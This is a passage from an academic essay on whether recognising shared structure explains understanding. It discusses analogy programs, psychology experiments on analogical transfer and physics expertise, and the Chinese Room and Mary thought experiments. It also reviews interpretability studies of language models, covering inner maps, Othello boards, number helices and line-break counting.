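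They also say that Copycat is itself hand-tailored. Its designers set the links between concepts and the depth of each concept, and Burns (1995), in *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, notes that they also wrote the codelets in advance. Suppose abc becomes abd, and a program has to choose what Mercury, Venus, Earth becomes. The engine could choose Mercury, Venus, Mars over Mercury, Venus, Jupiter if it had descriptions of the order of the alphabet and of the planets' distances from the Sun. Copycat could do so only if someone had already linked "closer to the Sun" with "earlier in the alphabet".

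Critics called Copycat's letters a toy domain, and Hofstadter answered that the label suits matching programs better, because they have words like "heat" but know nothing about heat. Forbus and colleagues concede this for some of their examples. They agree that a detailed model of a small world can be illuminating, but they reply with a count:

| | Copycat | PHINEAS |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of relation available | 26 | 174 |
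| Things in a sample problem | 9 | 11 |
| Relations in a sample problem | 15 | 88 |

These numbers are evidence against the complaint that matching programs handle only tiny descriptions. The complaint about who chose the contents of the descriptions still applies, since people also wrote PHINEAS's vocabulary and its physical theories.

The best part of the reply to that complaint is a way for a program to revise its descriptions. If two relations don't match, the program can look for a more general relation that covers both, or break each into parts. For example, "louder" becomes "greater in loudness" and "bigger" becomes "greater in size", so the two now share the relation "greater". Forbus and colleagues think children learn to do this. In one study, four-year-olds who had to match a black-grey-black pattern with either big-little-big or big-big-little chose at random. They could see the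 match after a lot of practice within each kind of pattern, or after learning a word for the pattern, such as "symmetry".

A general matching program can also do well on Copycat's puzzles. Burns and Holyoak (1994) found that ACME, which Holyoak had helped design, gave the most common human answers and some human answers that Copycat could never produce. A program can therefore produce these answers without Copycat's architecture, although ACME's success doesn't show how people reach them.

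### A looser match or a different ability

In *Presidential Lectures*, Hofstadter argues that we make an analogy whenever we apply a concept to something new, because no two instances of a concept are exactly alike. We use the concept of a shadow, for example, when we say that the dry land behind a mountain range is in a rain shadow. The green patch under a tree after a snowfall could be called a snow shadow, and a swimmer may live in the shadow of a mother who went to the Olympics. In the first two cases something blocks a flow, but the swimmer's case fits that description only loosely. Hofstadter admits that the view may claim too much. If every use of a word is an analogy, we still need to explain why some analogies take someone like Newton to find and others take no effort.

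Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017) also see the same process at work in tasks from visual perception to changes in scientific concepts, and hold that one-to-one mapping and systematicity apply to all of them. This is compatible with most of what Hofstadter says about categories, since a comparison could follow these rules even if people choose its terms in some other way.

Recognising an analogy takes more than matching structures, because people also choose a description under which a good match exists. The match need not be loose. The analogy between water and heat ignores most facts about both, and wyz treats forwards as backwards, but each preserves exactly the relations it keeps. Loosening the match would make recognition worse, because a matcher that accepts any rough resemblance between relations will find one almost everywhere. Choosing a description is a different ability from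 matching, although it uses matching. A failed match can prompt a new description, as it did with xyz and the hot brick, and a successful match is a reason to keep the description.

The critics were therefore right about where most of the difficulty lies, and those who replied were right that a separate matcher can be part of the solution. Neither side had a program that could find the terms of a description for itself. Copycat chose among about 60 concepts that its designers had picked, and PHINEAS used theories that people had written. Anyone who looks at the shapes of the letters can see that if b becomes p by being flipped over, d becomes q. Copycat has no description of those shapes, and slippage among its concepts would not supply one.

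## Whether recognising shared structure explains understanding

Recognising the analogy with water seems to improve a person's understanding of heat. We can turn this observation into a general account of understanding with three premises:

1. To understand something is to grasp how its parts depend on one another.
2. To grasp this is to have an inner structure that corresponds to those dependencies, and to be able to use it.
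3. We understand a new case by recognising that its structure is one we already hold.

Craik's idea of a small-scale model in the head is close to the second premise. Hofstadter's view that we make an analogy whenever we apply a concept is a strong version of the third. On his view, even someone who reads a newspaper article about a violent expulsion and thinks "ethnic cleansing", a phrase the article never uses, is making an analogy.

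### Checking a proof and understanding it

In *Science and Method* (1908), Poincaré remarked that someone can verify every step of a proof and still not understand it. Most people also want to know why the steps come in that order. He had earlier compared someone who only checks the steps to a chess spectator who can confirm that every move is legal but doesn't know what the players are trying to do.

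For example, the first n odd numbers add up to n². This is true for n = 1. If it is true for some n, adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1, which equals (n + 1)². So it is true for every n. A reader can accept each step of this proof and still wonder what odd numbers have to do with squares.

A picture makes the connection clearer. To turn a square of n by n dots into the next larger square, we add n dots along the top, n along one side and one in the corner, or 2n + 1 dots in all. The borders therefore contain successive odd numbers of dots. Someone who sees this can also work out that 7 + 9 = 16, because borders of 7 and 9 dots turn a square of 9 dots into a square of 25.

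This supports the first premise well but the second less so, because a reader who is good at algebra could get the same insight from the symbols, and a line of symbols isn't arranged like a square. The second premise is a hypothesis about how people store what they understand. Psychologists have tested the third premise more directly, by giving people a structure and seeing whether they use it.

### The radiation problem

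In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Gick and Holyoak used a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in its path, while a weak ray would harm neither. The best solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

Some people first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress in the middle of a country. Many roads lead to it, but the mines on them explode under any large force. The general divides the army into small groups, which march down different roads and arrive together. These are results from three of the experiments, counting partial solutions:

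| What people read first | Told to use it? | Solved the problem |
|---|---|---|
| No story | – | 8% of 50 |
| Fortress story | Yes | 76% of 47 |
| Fortress story and two unrelated stories, memorised | Yes | 92% of 12 |
| Fortress story and two unrelated stories, memorised | No | 20% of 15 |
| Fortress story alone, memorised | No | 41% of 17 |

The hint was only that one of the stories might help, not which one or how. People who weren't given the hint remembered the fortress story just as well, recalling about 34 of its 43 statements compared with 32 for those who were. Yet 12 of the 15 said they hadn't thought of using the stories. Starting on the problem before reading the story made no difference either. Of 20 people who did so, 35 per cent found the solution just after reading the story, and another 30 per cent after getting the hint.

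Some of these groups were small, but the pattern has held up. Pedone and colleagues (2001) reported that typically about 10 per cent of people solve the problem without a story, 30 per cent solve it with one, and a further 50 per cent solve it after a hint. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, repeated the 1980 study and again found that the hint helped. Hashemi and Tubau (2025), in *The effect of spatial structures on analogical problem solving*, found even less unprompted success. They had 64 students read and summarise the usual story. Although 92 per cent summarised it correctly, 5 per cent solved the problem before a hint and 36 per cent had solved it after one.

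People therefore often have a structure that fits a new problem, and can apply it, but don't notice that it fits. The third premise relies on recognition without explaining how it happens. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people often fail to retrieve useful analogous cases that are demonstrably in their memories. Goldwater and colleagues (2021) contrast this with the many distant analogies that have led to scientific discoveries. The two are compatible, since scientists may think about a problem for years, and historians mostly record the analogies that worked.

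People notice shared structure more easily when they have a more general description of the solution. *Whether Interleaving or Blocking Is More Effective for Long-Term Learning* recounts that people were more likely to solve the problem without a hint after reading two stories that differed on the surface, one about the general and one about a fire chief. Adding a statement of the principle to a pair of stories also helped in a replication that FORRT's *Schema induction and analogical transfer* records as successful. That replication came from a student project in which only 49 per cent of 176 replications succeeded, according to *Eleven years of student replication projects* (Boyce, Mathur and Frank, 2023).

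Hashemi and Tubau got a larger effect by asking students to invent a problem like the general's. Of the 40 who had read the usual story, 63 per cent then solved the radiation problem without a hint. Among those who had invented both a matching problem and a matching solution, the figure was 90 per cent. It fell to 45 per cent if the story had left out the sentences about the central fortress and the roads spreading out from it. Students may have inferred from the invention task that analogies mattered, and the comparison with students who wrote summaries is between separate studies. Still, the results suggest that working out what a solution depends on makes it easier to recognise elsewhere.

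### How novices and experts sort physics problems

Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, asked eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course to group 24 textbook problems by similarity of solution, without solving them.

Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average, but sorted the problems on different principles. All eight undergraduates grouped two problems about rotating discs, and seven grouped two about blocks on slopes. Six of the eight doctoral students paired two problems that looked quite different but could both be solved by the conservation of energy. Six also paired two that required Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration). The doctoral students took longer over the first sort, about 45 seconds per problem compared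 with 30, perhaps because they had to work out which law applied.

Follow-up studies suggest that the novices had trouble inferring features that a problem didn't state and knowing when to use each law. Eight novices and eight experts mostly picked out the same words when asked what made a problem difficult. But when two physicists explained how they would approach each problem, they mentioned features that the text didn't state, such as a "before and after" situation with no outside forces. Two novices given the same task mentioned springs, friction and gravity. In another study, a novice talked at length about slopes, including their angle and friction, but did not say when to use which law.

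Later researchers have had trouble repeating the sorting result. Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer, in *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures*, say that attempts frequently fail because the difference between experts and novices depends heavily on which problems the researcher chooses. Mason and Singh, in *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, tested three introductory classes of more than a hundred students each and found considerable overlap between the better students and physics graduate students. These findings don't support a strict division between novices who see only surfaces and experts who see only principles.

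The original study still illustrates how the description a person can give of a problem limits the structures they can recognise in it. It provides less evidence about the second premise. Chi and colleagues drew one expert's statements about slopes as a network of linked ideas, then rewrote them as a list of if-then rules. Both versions fitted the statements, so we can't tell from the study whether expertise consists of a map-like inner structure or a good set of rules.

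### Whether recognition needs an inner observer

Suppose that understanding requires comparing a new structure with a stored one, and that an observer inside the head looks at both and sees that they match. That observer has to understand what it sees. If its understanding also consists of comparing structures, it needs another observer inside it, and so on without end.

Daniel Dennett and other philosophers reply that we can divide a task that needs intelligence among less intelligent parts, and keep dividing until the remaining tasks need none. Comparison can plausibly be divided this way. The Structure-Mapping Engine finds the best match between water flow and heat flow by pairing identical words and adding up scores. The fruit fly's steering cells compare its heading with its goal, presumably without any single cell knowing where the fly is going.

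This reply stops the regress but also shows that comparison isn't enough for understanding. The engine compares the two descriptions correctly but understands nothing about heat. A defender of the proposal has to say what else the whole system needs, such as the ability to use the result to predict what the coffee will do.

Maxwell Bennett and Peter Hacker object more generally that only whole living animals can understand anything, so it makes no sense to say that part of a brain understands. Even if they are right about the word "understand", a person's understanding could still depend on brain parts that compare structures without understanding them.

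### When a shared structure misleads

In one version of Gick and Holyoak's story, the general digs a tunnel under the mines. Eight of the ten people who read it suggested operating on the patient or pushing a tube through the stomach wall, although the problem rules out an operation. Five of the ten who read no story made one of these suggestions. In another experiment, people solved the general's problem themselves. Of those who sent small groups down one road in succession, 42 per cent suggested spreading the radiation over time, compared with 14 per cent of the others. This wouldn't work, because the healthy tissue would receive as much radiation as the tumour. The instructions asked for every idea, including rejected ones, so some people may have known that their suggestions were bad.

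Scientists make similar mistakes. Light shares a good deal of structure with sound and water waves, and physicists who relied on the resemblance got many things right. But they also wrongly concluded that light needs a medium, the ether, because sound and water waves need one.

A defender can say that these are misunderstandings, and that the proposal explains them well, because people applied a structure that the new case didn't have. That explanation of the mistakes seems right. But a false analogy can produce the same feeling of recognition as a good one, so people need some other way to tell them apart.

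Gick and Holyoak point out a mismatch even in the good analogy. Mines would destroy the general's own army, whereas the strong ray would destroy the tissue around it. The mismatch is harmless because the solution depends only on avoiding a concentrated force along any one path. To know this, a person has to grasp how the parts of the medical problem depend on one another, which is what the first premise calls understanding. The analogy can suggest the right dependencies, but a person needs knowledge of the new case to check them.

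### The Chinese Room

John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that no set of formal relations is enough for understanding. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the symbols by their shapes and passes back the symbols the rulebook specifies. His answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. A computer following the same rules would have nothing that he lacks, so it wouldn't understand Chinese either.

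The argument threatens the second premise because the rulebook could include any structure. It might contain the distances between four Chinese towns and instructions for using them to answer questions about journeys. Searle could follow the instructions correctly without knowing that they were about towns.

According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the room, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and work outside the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But this assumes that anything in him that understands Chinese must be the English-speaking Searle. If someone told a joke in Chinese, the memorised system could explain it in Chinese, while Searle, asked in English, would not know there had been a joke. That looks more like two systems in one head than one system that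 fails to understand.

In the robot reply, the program runs in a machine with cameras and limbs, so its symbols are connected to the things they stand for. Searle answers that the cameras would only send more symbols to the man in the room. That is true, but to conclude that the whole machine doesn't understand the symbols, Searle has to assume that it can't understand them if the man doesn't. The systems reply disputes that assumption.

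In another reply, the program simulates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagines a man doing this with water pipes and valves, and thinks it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He concludes that a simulation copies the formal pattern of the brain's activity but not the brain's power to cause understanding. He doesn't explain what gives brains this power, so his conclusion depends on the intuition about the pipes. Critics have questioned whether intuitions about such a vast, slow system are reliable.

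The thought experiment therefore doesn't prove that the room lacks understanding, but it does illustrate a problem already raised by the road and the four tones. A pattern of relations doesn't determine what it is about. To understand a question about towns, a system needs a connection to towns as well as the right pattern, and the second premise doesn't explain where that connection comes from.

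### Colours and pains

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and learned every physical fact about colour vision. She would know how similar any two colours look and how each one affects the brain. Jackson thought she would still learn what it is like to see red when she first saw a ripe tomato.

The finding that human colour similarities are not symmetrical doesn't answer this. It means that each colour has its own place in the structure, and Mary could work out which place red occupies. But she knew that before she left the room, so it can't be what she learns when she leaves. Similarly, a doctor born unable to feel pain could learn what causes each kind of pain and which ones are worse, and could understand a patient's illness very well.

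David Lewis replied that Mary gains abilities, such as imagining and recognising red, but no new knowledge of facts. If Lewis is right, her case doesn't threaten the claim that all facts are physical. It still poses a difficulty for the structural proposal, because she had the whole structure without those abilities. A defender can fairly say that knowing what red is like differs from understanding how colour vision works. The first premise must then be limited to understanding how and why things happen, which makes it more plausible.

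### What the proposal explains and what it presupposes

Within those limits, the first premise is convincing. A grasp of dependencies explains why someone who understands a proof can answer questions the proof does not cover, and why someone who knows what a solution depends on can adapt it. The second premise offers a plausible mechanism, but the experiments on problem solving do not rule out others. A matching structure also needs a connection to the world before it can be about anything.

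The third premise explains least. It presupposes a suitable description of the new case, some way of noticing that an old structure fits, and enough independent knowledge to reject a false match. It also can't be true of everything we understand, because if we understood every new case through an old one, we could never have understood the first. Hofstadter suggests that babies begin with a few small concepts and gradually combine them into larger ones, which lets them understand whole events that they couldn't before. This could explain how a small stock of structures grows into a large one, but the smallest concepts must come from something other than analogy.

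## Structures found inside language models, and whether they are used

It is hard to tell whether a person solving the radiation problem understands it through an inner map, because nobody can record every neuron in that person's brain. Language models are easier to study because researchers can record the output of every unit, change any of those outputs and run the model again. Since about 2021, researchers have found structures inside these models that correspond to colours, places, dates, game boards and numbers. Showing that a model uses such a structure is harder than finding it, and usually requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the model's internal activity.

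### Colours, places and dates

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared colour words in three early language models with colours as people see them. They used a survey in which 51 English speakers named 330 colour samples. They placed the samples in a colour space where distance reflects how different two colours look, and averaged the samples given each of the 18 most common names. They then recorded each model's activity for the same words, for example in simple sentences about the colour of a skirt, and compared how similar the words were to one another in the model with how similar the colours were in the colour space.

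The match was modest. When the words appeared in sentences from the web, the best layer of the model BERT reached a rank correlation of 0.26, which means the two rankings of similarity agreed on about 63 per cent of comparisons, where chance would give 50. A much simpler program that assigns each word a fixed list of numbers reached 0.23, and counts of which words occur near each other reached 0.17. Much of the correspondence could therefore be obtained from basic statistics of text. Abdou and colleagues did not intervene on the models, so their study does not show whether the models used the correspondence.

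Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for something closer to a literal map. They ran the names of almost 40,000 places, such as Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea, through Meta's Llama-2 models and recorded the activity at the last token of each name. They then trained a simple probe to read latitude and longitude from that activity by multiplying each number in it by a weight and adding up the results. Williams writes that Gurnee and Tegmark also trained the language models, but they used existing models and trained only the probes.

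The probe was tested on places left out of its training, and its readings from the largest model accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude. The figure was 86 per cent for places in the United States but only 36 per cent for places in New York City, many of which are obscure. Probes for dates accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in when historical figures died, and 89 per cent in when songs, films and books came out. More flexible probes did hardly any better, so a straight direction in the model's state space is enough to read off a latitude or a date.

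### The limits of probes

A probe can supply a structure that the model lacks. Suppose a model has only a separate marker for each country. A probe could learn to output "46° north" for France's marker and "36° north" for Japan's. Its outputs would form a rough map of the world, even if nothing in the model placed France closer to Germany than to Japan.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested this possibility by leaving one country's places out of a probe's training data, then using the probe to predict their locations. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. For the largest model, leaving the country out raised this error from 7 per cent to 16 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The probe usually put the missing country in the right direction from the others, but not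 in the right spot. They consider this weak evidence that the model has a map-like structure of its own.

A probe can also succeed by memorising its training examples. To check for this, Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours so that they no longer matched their words, retrained the probe, and subtracted its remaining success from the original result. Untrained networks are another useful comparison, because even a network with random weights preserves some information about its input.

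Neither check shows that the rest of the model uses what the probe reads. The information could play no part in the model's processing, like the colours of the neurons that happened to match the order of four towns. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, add that several structures may be readable from the same activity, and a probe cannot show which one the model relies on. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, treat a readout that the tester supplies as part of the measuring instrument. In their view, evidence that a system itself interprets its states that way must come from its own mechanisms.

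Gurnee and Tegmark found a single unit in the smallest Llama-2 model whose activity varied with release dates, and ran a small test of whether the model uses it. They gave the model the title and creator of a song, a film or a book, followed by "was written in 19", so that it had to supply the decade. Holding the unit at different values changed the predicted decade in all three cases. The model evidently uses this unit, but the experiment doesn't show that it uses any relation between one date and another. The unit might work like the strip in a thermostat, with each value producing its own response.

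### The Othello network

The board game Othello allows a stricter test, because researchers know exactly what the correct inner structure would be. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves. It received only the names of 60 squares in the order of play, without the rules or a picture of the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its first choice of move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because when Li and colleagues trained another network without any of the games that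 start with one of the four possible opening moves, its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

A flexible probe identified each square as empty, black or white with an error rate of 1.7 per cent at the best layer, compared with about 26 per cent for an untrained network. Li and colleagues then changed the network's activity until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, and let the network continue. If the network relied on an inner board, its moves should be legal on the edited board, even where they were illegal on the real one.

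They tried this on 1,000 positions, counting as errors both the legal moves the network missed and the illegal moves it proposed. Measured against the edited board, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left its activity unchanged. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could have produced the edited board, and the network averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. These cases are especially convincing because such boards could not have appeared in training.

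Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler description of the inner board. Simple probes had failed to read black and white because the network encodes discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move, so the code for a black disc changes every turn. A simple probe for "mine" and "yours" correctly read 99.6 per cent of squares at the best layer, compared with about 75 per cent for black and white. Nanda and colleagues could also change the network's encoding of a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding a fixed vector (a list of numbers) to the activity at each layer. The network then made an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

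The network's use of its inner board comes close to what Shea requires of an exploited correspondence. Whether a move is legal depends on the contents of several squares in a line, so the network has to combine its states for those squares according to the board's layout. However, the edits changed only the contents of squares, not the relations between them. Li and colleagues also found that the directions in state space that represent the board's 64 squares form a rough grid. This grid matches the board more literally, but the edits don't show whether the network uses the grid.

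The network also does not rely on its internal board for every prediction. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about halfway through a game, the correct moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. A shortcut may be enough when few squares are empty. Edits to the internal board still worked late in the game, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network probably uses more than one method at once. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) still sums up later research as a two-step account, in which the network updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves.

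When Li and colleagues edited the network's representation of a disc at only one layer, the next layer sometimes reversed the edit. This looks like error detection, Gładziejewski's fourth condition, but the information the network still had about the original moves may simply have overridden the edit, as a landmark may override a fly's earlier sense of its heading.

### Turning countries into capitals

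Some relations between words correspond to fixed steps in a state space. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) gives a well-known example from a program that assigns each word a list of numbers:

Paris − France + Italy ≈ Rome

In other words, the step from France to Paris is about the same as the step from Italy to Rome.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found that a language model uses vector addition while it answers questions. They asked GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, for the capital of Poland, and worked out which word each layer would have produced if it had been the last. By layer 18 the leading word was "Poland". At layer 19 the model added a vector to its activity, and the leading word became "Warsaw".

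They then inserted this vector into unrelated text. One prompt repeated the words "table mug free China", which gives no cue for a capital. The model would normally continue the pattern with "China", but with the vector it produced "Beijing". Across the world's countries, the correct capital rose from about 10th place to about 3rd in the model's ranking of possible next words. It reached first place in 21.3 per cent of cases, and in about 37 per cent the vector had no real effect. Sometimes the model produced the wrong capital, such as Vienna for Armenia.

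A similar vector that capitalises words put the right answer first 53.5 per cent of the time, but one for the past tense did so only 7.8 per cent of the time. The method worked only for one-to-one relations, such as that between a country and its capital. The effect on capital cities was also smaller in GPT-J, a larger model. In one example from a separate study, *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-J normally continued "When you think of Netherlands" with tulips, windmills and cheese, but continued with Amsterdam after the researchers added a country-to-capital vector.

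Williams suggests that a model might work out the step from France to Paris in an example and apply the same step to Poland. If so, its processing would respond to a relation between inner states. Williams acknowledges that this goes beyond the evidence. The question might instead trigger a stored "capital" vector, with no comparison of France and Paris. Even then, adding that vector to the vectors for many countries works only if each capital's vector lies in about the same direction from its country's, so the model's success would still depend on this regular arrangement.

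### Moving cities on the inner map

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models use coordinates like those Gurnee and Tegmark found. They trained a probe to read the locations of cities from GPT-Neo, a small model. Then they changed the model's activity to move the probe's reading closer to or further from the city's true location, and asked the model which country the city was in.

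Moving the reading closer to the right answer raised the model's accuracy by only 0.0018, or about one extra correct answer in 550. Moving it away reduced accuracy from about 50 per cent to almost zero. Chen and colleagues think the model had little to gain because it was already using nearly all of its information about location. Alternatively, accuracy may have fallen so far because 80 rounds of pushing the activity away from the right answer damaged it in ways unrelated to location.

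A more specific edit is better evidence because it predicts which wrong answer should appear. Chen and colleagues shifted the model's activity for Tokyo until the probe's output was the location of Buenos Aires. A classifier they had trained to name countries from the model's last layer then gave higher scores to Argentina and Brazil and lower ones to Japan, China and South Korea, but the change was too small to alter the classifier's final answer. The coordinates seem to have some influence, though the model must also have other information about which country Tokyo is in.

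### Good routes from an incoherent map

A network can perform well and pass a probe test without having a coherent map. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on journeys through Manhattan, based on the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each journey consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. The true map had 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street.

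The network trained on shortest routes did very well by the usual measures. It found the shortest route for 97 per cent of the new journeys, and a probe could read its current intersection 91 per cent of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network treated equivalent situations alike. Two cars at the same intersection with the same destination have the same routes open to them, however they got there. The network scored 0.10 on a measure of whether it allowed the same continuations in such cases, where the true map scores 1. A network trained on random journeys scored 0.50. This test measured the relations among the map's elements, the intersections, whereas the probe had recovered the elements themselves.

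Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map implied by the second network's routes, interpreting the routes charitably where they could. The map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have needed bridges to pass over others. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan, so occasional slips do not explain the network's map.

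An incoherent map matters when something unexpected happens. The researchers sometimes forced a detour by replacing the network's next turn with the legal turn it had rated least likely. Without detours, the shortest-route network completed 99 per cent of journeys validly. It completed 66 per cent when each turn had a 1 per cent chance of a detour, and only 6 per cent when the chance was 10 per cent. The network trained on random journeys was much more robust, and still completed 74 per cent when random detours replaced three-quarters of its turns.

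Othello networks showed the same contrast. The one trained on random games handled unexpected moves almost perfectly, while one trained on about 110,000 championship games failed immediately. This is probably because expert players, like drivers who take the shortest route, leave too many situations unexplored for a network to learn how those situations are related.

Vafa and colleagues use a simple game to explain why correct next steps are weak evidence of a good inner map. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random has no information about the board, yet it makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions because columns are rarely full.

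### Orbits without Newton's law

The 2025 study by Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned the law behind them. In Newton's theory, the force between two bodies depends on their masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r between them:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. The network learned from simulated solar systems and accurately predicted the paths of planets in new ones. The researchers then trained it further on a small number of examples in which the correct answer was the force on a planet. If it already had a structure like Newton's, a few examples should have been enough. Instead its predictions were poor, and the formula that best fitted them made no physical sense. Different samples of solar systems even gave different formulas.

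They applied the same idea to Othello, giving each board a random label of 0 or 1 and training networks on a few examples. A network that generalises by the state of the board should give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and should often give different labels to different boards. Instead, the networks tended to group boards with the same legal next moves.

This is consistent with the editing experiments, which test whether a structure contributes to the original task. Retraining tests whether the structure is readily available for other tasks. The network can use its inner board to choose moves and still rely on something simpler, the set of legal moves, when it has to learn a new task.

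The failure with orbits depends partly on how the network is designed and trained. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that forces did not emerge even in a network the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens, then tests several changes. With smoother encoding of positions and some noise in training, the network learned to fit ellipses, as Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. When it could use only the most recent positions, its activity came to encode forces. An ellipse is also a real structure in the world, so the network that fit ellipses had matched something true about orbits, though not the structure that explains them.

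### Curved structures and structures formed within a prompt

Recent work has found structures inside language models that are more complicated than a single direction, and clearer evidence of how models use them. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Moving a point around the circle changed the models' answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

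Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), found that three mid-sized models place whole numbers along a kind of helix. One part of the activity increases steadily with the number, and other parts go round in circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On a circle with period T, the number a has the angle

θ = 360° × a / T

so adding numbers amounts to adding angles. Take 27 + 15 on the circle with period 10. The angle for 27 is 972°, or two full turns and 252°, and the angle for 15 is one full turn and 180°. Together 252° and 180° make one full turn and 72°, which is the angle for any number ending in 2. The circle gives the last digit of 42, and the other parts help to fix the rest. This is a homomorphism, because it preserves addition but gives 2, 12 and 42 the same angle.

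Kantamneni and Tegmark then replaced a model's activity for one number with the point on the fitted helix for another. The sums it gave changed largely as if the question had contained the second number. The relation between the points matters here because the model has to combine two angles to reach the right third one. The two researchers could not work out exactly how the models do this.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), a study by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks when it continues a text with lines of fixed width. The model represents the number of characters so far in the current line as a position on a curve that winds through several dimensions, and it represents the line width on a similar curve. Some components of the model compare the two by rotating one curve relative to the other so that they match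 best when the line is almost full. Altering the represented count changed where the model predicted line breaks.

This mechanism is much like the fruit fly's steering system, which compares a heading with a goal. It is among the best evidence that a language model uses a structural correspondence, although the things it tracks are themselves features of text. Inserting the symbols "@@", which mark positions in some computer files, could disrupt the count.

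Models can also form new structures while they read a prompt. Core Francisco Park and colleagues, in *In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), assigned familiar words such as "apple" and "bird" to the points of a grid, then gave a language model a long list of the words visited on a random walk between neighbouring points. As the list grew, the model's activity for the words stopped reflecting their usual meanings and came to match the grid. When the words were days of the week, the new arrangement appeared but did not displace the usual one.

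The model may not need this grid to predict the next word, because it could check which words followed the current one earlier. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), Michael Lepori and colleagues found that models with downloadable weights had difficulty using such structures in simple tasks, even when the structures were encoded in the models' activity.

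The table sets out the evidence for each structure.

| Structure | Correspondence shown | Use shown by intervention | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarities among colours | Modest match for 18 colour words | Not tested | Simple word statistics match almost as well |
| Locations of places | Probe accounts for 91% of variation worldwide | Pushing cities away from their true locations ruins answers about countries | Moving Tokyo to Buenos Aires does not change the country chosen |
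| Dates | Probe accounts for 84–89% of variation for people and works | Changing one unit changes the predicted decade | No test of relations between dates |
| Othello board | Probe reads up to 99.6% of squares | Edited boards lead to the right new moves | Possible shortcuts late in games; poor transfer to new tasks |
| Countries and capitals | Similar step from many countries to their capitals | Added vector puts the right capital first in 21.3% of cases | No real effect in about 37%; works only for one-to-one relations |
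| Streets of Manhattan | Probe reads the current intersection at least 91% of the time | Not tested; detours changed the route, not the inner activity | Incoherent map; shortest-route network fails after detours |
| Planetary orbits | Accurate paths in new solar systems | Not tested; further training tested transfer | No consistent law of force, unless the network sees only recent positions |
| Whole numbers | Helix that preserves addition | Moving a number along the helix changes the sum | Exact method of combining numbers unknown |
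| Position in a line of text | Curves for character count and line width | Changing the count changes line breaks | Certain symbols disrupt the count |
| Grid described in a prompt | Activity comes to match the grid | Not established | Models have difficulty using the grid in other tasks |

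## Whether a machine's inner structure is about the world

Claude 3.5 Haiku's count of the characters in a line is about text, but it is harder to say what the coordinates of cities inside a language model are about. A model that has learned only from text has had no contact with any city, so its coordinates might be about where the cities are or only about how people use the cities' names.

### An octopus on the telegraph line

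In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. They imagined two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who message each other through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at detecting patterns and remembers which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders, sending whatever the other would probably have sent.

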